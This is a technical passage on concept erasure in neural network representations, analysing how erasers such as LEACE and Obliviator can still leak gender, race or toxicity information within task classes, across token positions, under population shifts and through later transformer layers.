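Pont and Garth measured leakage within task classes in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (October 2026). They erased a concept from four datasets and then trained a separate linear probe on each task class. For the biographies, for example, they trained one gender probe on surgeons and another on nurses. At test time, they tested each example with the probe for its true task class. The score is twice the balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two concept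 classes) minus 100, so 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Dataset and task | Erased concept | Untouched vectors | After LEACE | After Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, type of bird | Land or water background | 85.7 | 72.4 | 63.3 |
| Bias in Bios, surgeon or nurse | Gender | 98.6 | 95.1 | 86.4 |
| DIAL-Mention, mentions a user | Race | 61.8 | 38.1 | 30.8 |
| Jigsaw, toxic or not | Mention of gender or sexual orientation | 51.9 | 33.4 | 24.3 |

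The comparison covers erasers whose ordinary linear leakage was below 10 on the same scale, or below 55% balanced accuracy. Yet after LEACE, a linear probe could still identify gender among people in the same profession with 97.5% balanced accuracy.

The correlation between profession and gender helps explain this. In 88.5% of the test biographies, the person has the profession that is more common for their gender. Suppose a coordinate is higher for surgeons than for nurses. Men are more often surgeons, so their overall average would also be higher than women's unless men scored lower than women within at least one profession. LEACE makes the overall averages equal, so if the coordinate still separates the professions, it must also differ by gender within at least one of them.

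The experiment tests linear guardedness, so it does not show what happens after a representation becomes independent of the concept. A nonlinear probe that was not given the profession scored 98.1 on gender after LEACE and 93.4 after Obliviator. Pont and Garth chose each eraser's settings by its linear leakage, so Obliviator may have stopped long before it approached independence.

### What conditional independence costs

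When the task correlates with the concept, ordinary and conditional independence conflict. Suppose that Y has two values and that Z satisfies conditional independence. For any region A of the representation space,

P(Z in A | C = c) = P(Z in A | Y = 0) + P(Y = 1 | C = c) × [P(Z in A | Y = 1) − P(Z in A | Y = 0)].

If Z is also independent of C, the left side is the same for women and men. But P(Y = 1 | C = c) differs between them, so the term in square brackets must be zero for every region. Z then has the same distribution for surgeons as for nurses, so it contains no information about the profession.

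The group sizes that Pont and Garth report for the biographies are enough to calculate the limits:

| Requirement on Z | Highest possible profession accuracy | Gender accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of gender | 68.7% | 59.1% (chance) |
| Independent of gender within each profession | 100% | 88.5% |
| Both | 58.2% (chance) | 59.1% (chance) |

The first limit exists because a classifier on Z must predict each profession equally often for women and men. Under the condition in the second row, Z can be the profession itself. Someone who already knows a person's profession then learns nothing more about their gender from Z, but anyone else can use Z to guess gender correctly most of the time. So the choice between these conditions depends on what the attacker is likely to know.

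These limits also help check whether the erasers achieved independence. A linear classifier predicted profession with 76.6% accuracy after LEACE and 75.1% after Obliviator. Both exceed the 68.7% limit, so neither set of vectors can have been independent of gender.

With more than two occupations, the conflict is less severe. If medicine and education each employed the same proportion of women, Z could distinguish the two fields without revealing gender, even to someone who knew the exact occupation. But Z would still have to omit distinctions within each field that correlate with gender, such as that between nurses and surgeons.

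### Two positions that reveal the concept together

A language model computes a vector for every token (a word or part of a word), and the missing information can be in another token's vector. Suppose the vector at one position holds Y and the vector at another holds C XOR Y. Each is independent of C, so an eraser that treats positions separately has nothing to remove from either, but the two vectors together determine C.

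Averaging the two numbers is enough to recover C, because the average is 0 or 1 when C is 0 and always one half when C is 1. Averaging over positions is a standard way to turn token vectors into a single vector for the whole text, so it could reveal a concept that was absent from every individual position. Akbari et al. and Simai et al. avoid this problem for GPT-2, DeepSeek and LLaMA by averaging first and erasing afterwards. This protects the averaged vector, but not the token vectors if someone else has access to them.

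Testing every pair of positions would not be enough either. If nine positions hold independent fair coin flips and a tenth holds the XOR of C with all nine, any nine of the ten positions are jointly independent of C, but all ten together determine it. Joint independence rules this out by requiring the entire sequence of vectors to have the same distribution for every value of C.

In theory, joint independence requires losing only the information that the whole sequence holds about C, which is at most one bit for a concept with two classes, however long the text. In the two-position example, the original vectors hold two bits and the eraser must discard one, though position-by-position independence would have allowed it to keep both.

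Joint independence is much harder to achieve in practice. One layer of BERT represents a 100-token text with 76,800 numbers, compared with 768 for a single vector. The eraser would have to match distributions across all of them, and a probe would have to search the same space for any remaining dependence. Keeping only one position would make the problem manageable but lose whatever the other positions contributed to the task.

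### A new mix of cases

Whether an eraser's output is independent of the concept depends on the population as well as the eraser. Suppose Y equals 1 in 90% of new cases, while C is still a fair coin independent of Y. Z differs from C whenever Y is 1, so guessing the opposite of Z is right 90% of the time. With the same eraser, Z now carries 0.53 bits of information about the concept, up from zero in the training mix.

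A probe trained on the old mix would miss this because Z was unrelated to C there. It would still score about 50% on the new cases. An attacker with labelled examples from the new population would quickly learn to recover C by reversing Z, and someone who knew that Y had become common could do so without labels. Checking an eraser in a new setting therefore requires probes trained on data from that setting.

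Independence still holds if the share of women rises from 46% to 80% but the biographies within each gender keep the same distribution. The erased vectors within each gender then keep their distribution too, and because the distributions for women and men were equal before, they remain equal. Independence can fail when the other content changes, such as the mix of occupations, dialects or topics.

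In the skewed-sampling experiment described earlier, Akbari and colleagues found that erasing race from DIAL-Sentiment reduced sentiment accuracy more as the skew increased. They used 300-dimensional vectors from DeepMoji, a language model trained to predict emojis, and did not give their eraser sentiment labels.

Part of that loss in accuracy is unavoidable. If half the tweets are happy and half are sad, and 80% of the happy ones and 20% of the sad ones are in African-American English, no representation independent of race can support more than 70% accuracy on sentiment.

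The experiment tests how well erasure works when the sample is skewed, but not whether independence carries over to another population, because it trains a new eraser on each mix. A transfer test would train the eraser on the evenly mixed tweets, freeze it, apply it to the 80/20 tweets and train new probes there.

The Waterbirds images do involve a change of population. They show birds pasted onto land or water scenes, and the background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training images but only 50% of the test images. Pont and Garth measured accuracy separately for each of the four combinations of bird and background. LEACE reduced the lowest accuracy from 56.5% to 13.7%. Their own preprocessing step trains a small network to separate bird type from background, and running it before LEACE raised the lowest accuracy to 74.5%. A nonlinear probe still scored 78.6 on the background after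 both steps, compared with 74.6 after LEACE alone, so removal of the background does not explain the improvement.

The ordinary leakage probes were also trained on the 95% mix, so a low score on the evenly mixed test images does not show that a probe trained on an even mix would fail.

To guard against such changes, Z would have to be independent of C in every population where someone might use it. When Y has two values, independence in just two populations already requires Z and C to be conditionally independent given Y, if the share of cases with Y = 1 differs between the populations and C and Y are independent in both. Any difference in Z between the concept groups among cases with Y = 0 would have to cancel the difference among cases with Y = 1 under both weightings, which is possible only if both differences are zero.

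If the correlation between C and Y can also change, Z cannot retain any information about Y. For the surgeons and nurses, profession accuracy would fall to 58.2%, the chance level. It is more realistic to list the populations in which people will use the eraser and require independence in each. The fewer and more similar these populations are, the more information about the task Z can retain.

### Linear classifiers that reveal a linearly erased concept

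The concept can also return in a way that affects only linear erasure. Developers often train a linear classifier for a task on erased vectors and assume that its predictions cannot reveal the concept. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows that this assumption can fail when the task has more than two classes.

A vector that contains both Y and C XOR Y, coded as −1 and +1, forms the XOR pattern, with each value of C in two opposite quadrants of a plane. A linear probe learns nothing from it. Now train a linear classifier to predict which quadrant a point is in. It computes one score for each quadrant, using weights that point towards

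(1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1),

and chooses the highest score. The prediction identifies the quadrant, and the quadrant determines C.

The four scores are linear functions of the vector, so a linear probe still cannot find C in them. Choosing the largest score is a nonlinear step, and it makes C available. Ravfogel and colleagues generalise the example to data divided into any number of such regions, each containing only one value of the concept. They prove that some multiclass linear classifier can then recover almost all of the concept's one bit of information from vectors that are guarded against linear prediction.

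They prove that predictions on a two-class task cannot leak the concept if no rule that thresholds a linear score can predict the concept from the vectors. This holds because applying one such rule to the output of another gives a rule of the same kind. But equal class averages do not guarantee this condition. In the earlier example, where men all score 0 and women score −1 or +1, a task classifier with its threshold at one half gives a positive answer only for women.

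Full independence rules out both leaks. The predicted class is a function of the erased vector, so by the data processing inequality it contains no information about C, however many classes there are.

### Later layers that restore the concept

Independence at a single position does not give the same protection inside a language model, because later layers receive more than the edited vector. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, attention lets each position draw on vectors at other positions. Suppose someone erases gender from the last token's vector at layer 10. The vector for "she" near the start of the text is unchanged, so attention in layer 11 can copy gender from there into the last position. The last position's new vector then depends on unedited vectors as well as the erased one, so the data processing inequality does not rule this out.

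The information that attention copies from another token doesn't have to reveal gender by itself. If the edited position holds C XOR Y, where C is gender, attention only has to copy in Y. The small neural network that follows in the same layer can then compute C.

In their work on toxicity, Simai and colleagues edit the final layer because, they say, later attention to unmodified positions partly undoes an edit made in an earlier block. They give no figure for how much of the concept returns.

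*LEACE* addresses this with concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer. If attention copies the concept back after one edit, the next edit can remove it again. Repeated erasure also matters because a nonlinear layer can turn a pattern with equal class averages into one that a linear probe can read, even if the eraser has edited every position. But each edit guarantees only linear guardedness, so the next layer may still use the nonlinear information that remains.

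A single edit that made the vectors at all positions of one layer jointly independent of the concept would solve both problems, because the later layers compute only from those vectors. When the model generates text, however, each new token passes through the earlier layers, where attention can still draw on the unedited prompt. The edit must therefore also cover the new positions, and the vectors at all positions, old and new, must be jointly independent of the concept.

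Repeated editing can degrade the generated text. When Simai and colleagues replaced the final-layer vector at every generation step with one rebuilt from their 512-number code, perplexity rose from 3.44 to 2,807. (Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is under the unedited model, so lower is better.) Encoding and decoding the vectors without changing the concept did similar damage, so the problem was imperfect reconstruction. A 2,048-number code trained on the last four positions of each prompt reduced perplexity to 10.9.

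The main toxicity results come from a method that keeps each original vector and adds only the difference between its decoded non-toxic and toxic versions. At one setting, this lowered the toxicity score from 0.163 to 0.074, with a perplexity of 3.81. But because the original vector remains in the sum, even a perfectly independent code would not make the result independent of toxicity.

Replacing every vector completely would not guarantee that the generated text is independent of the concept either. Each step's vector could be independent of toxicity on its own while the words from several steps together reveal it, just as the two token positions together reveal C.
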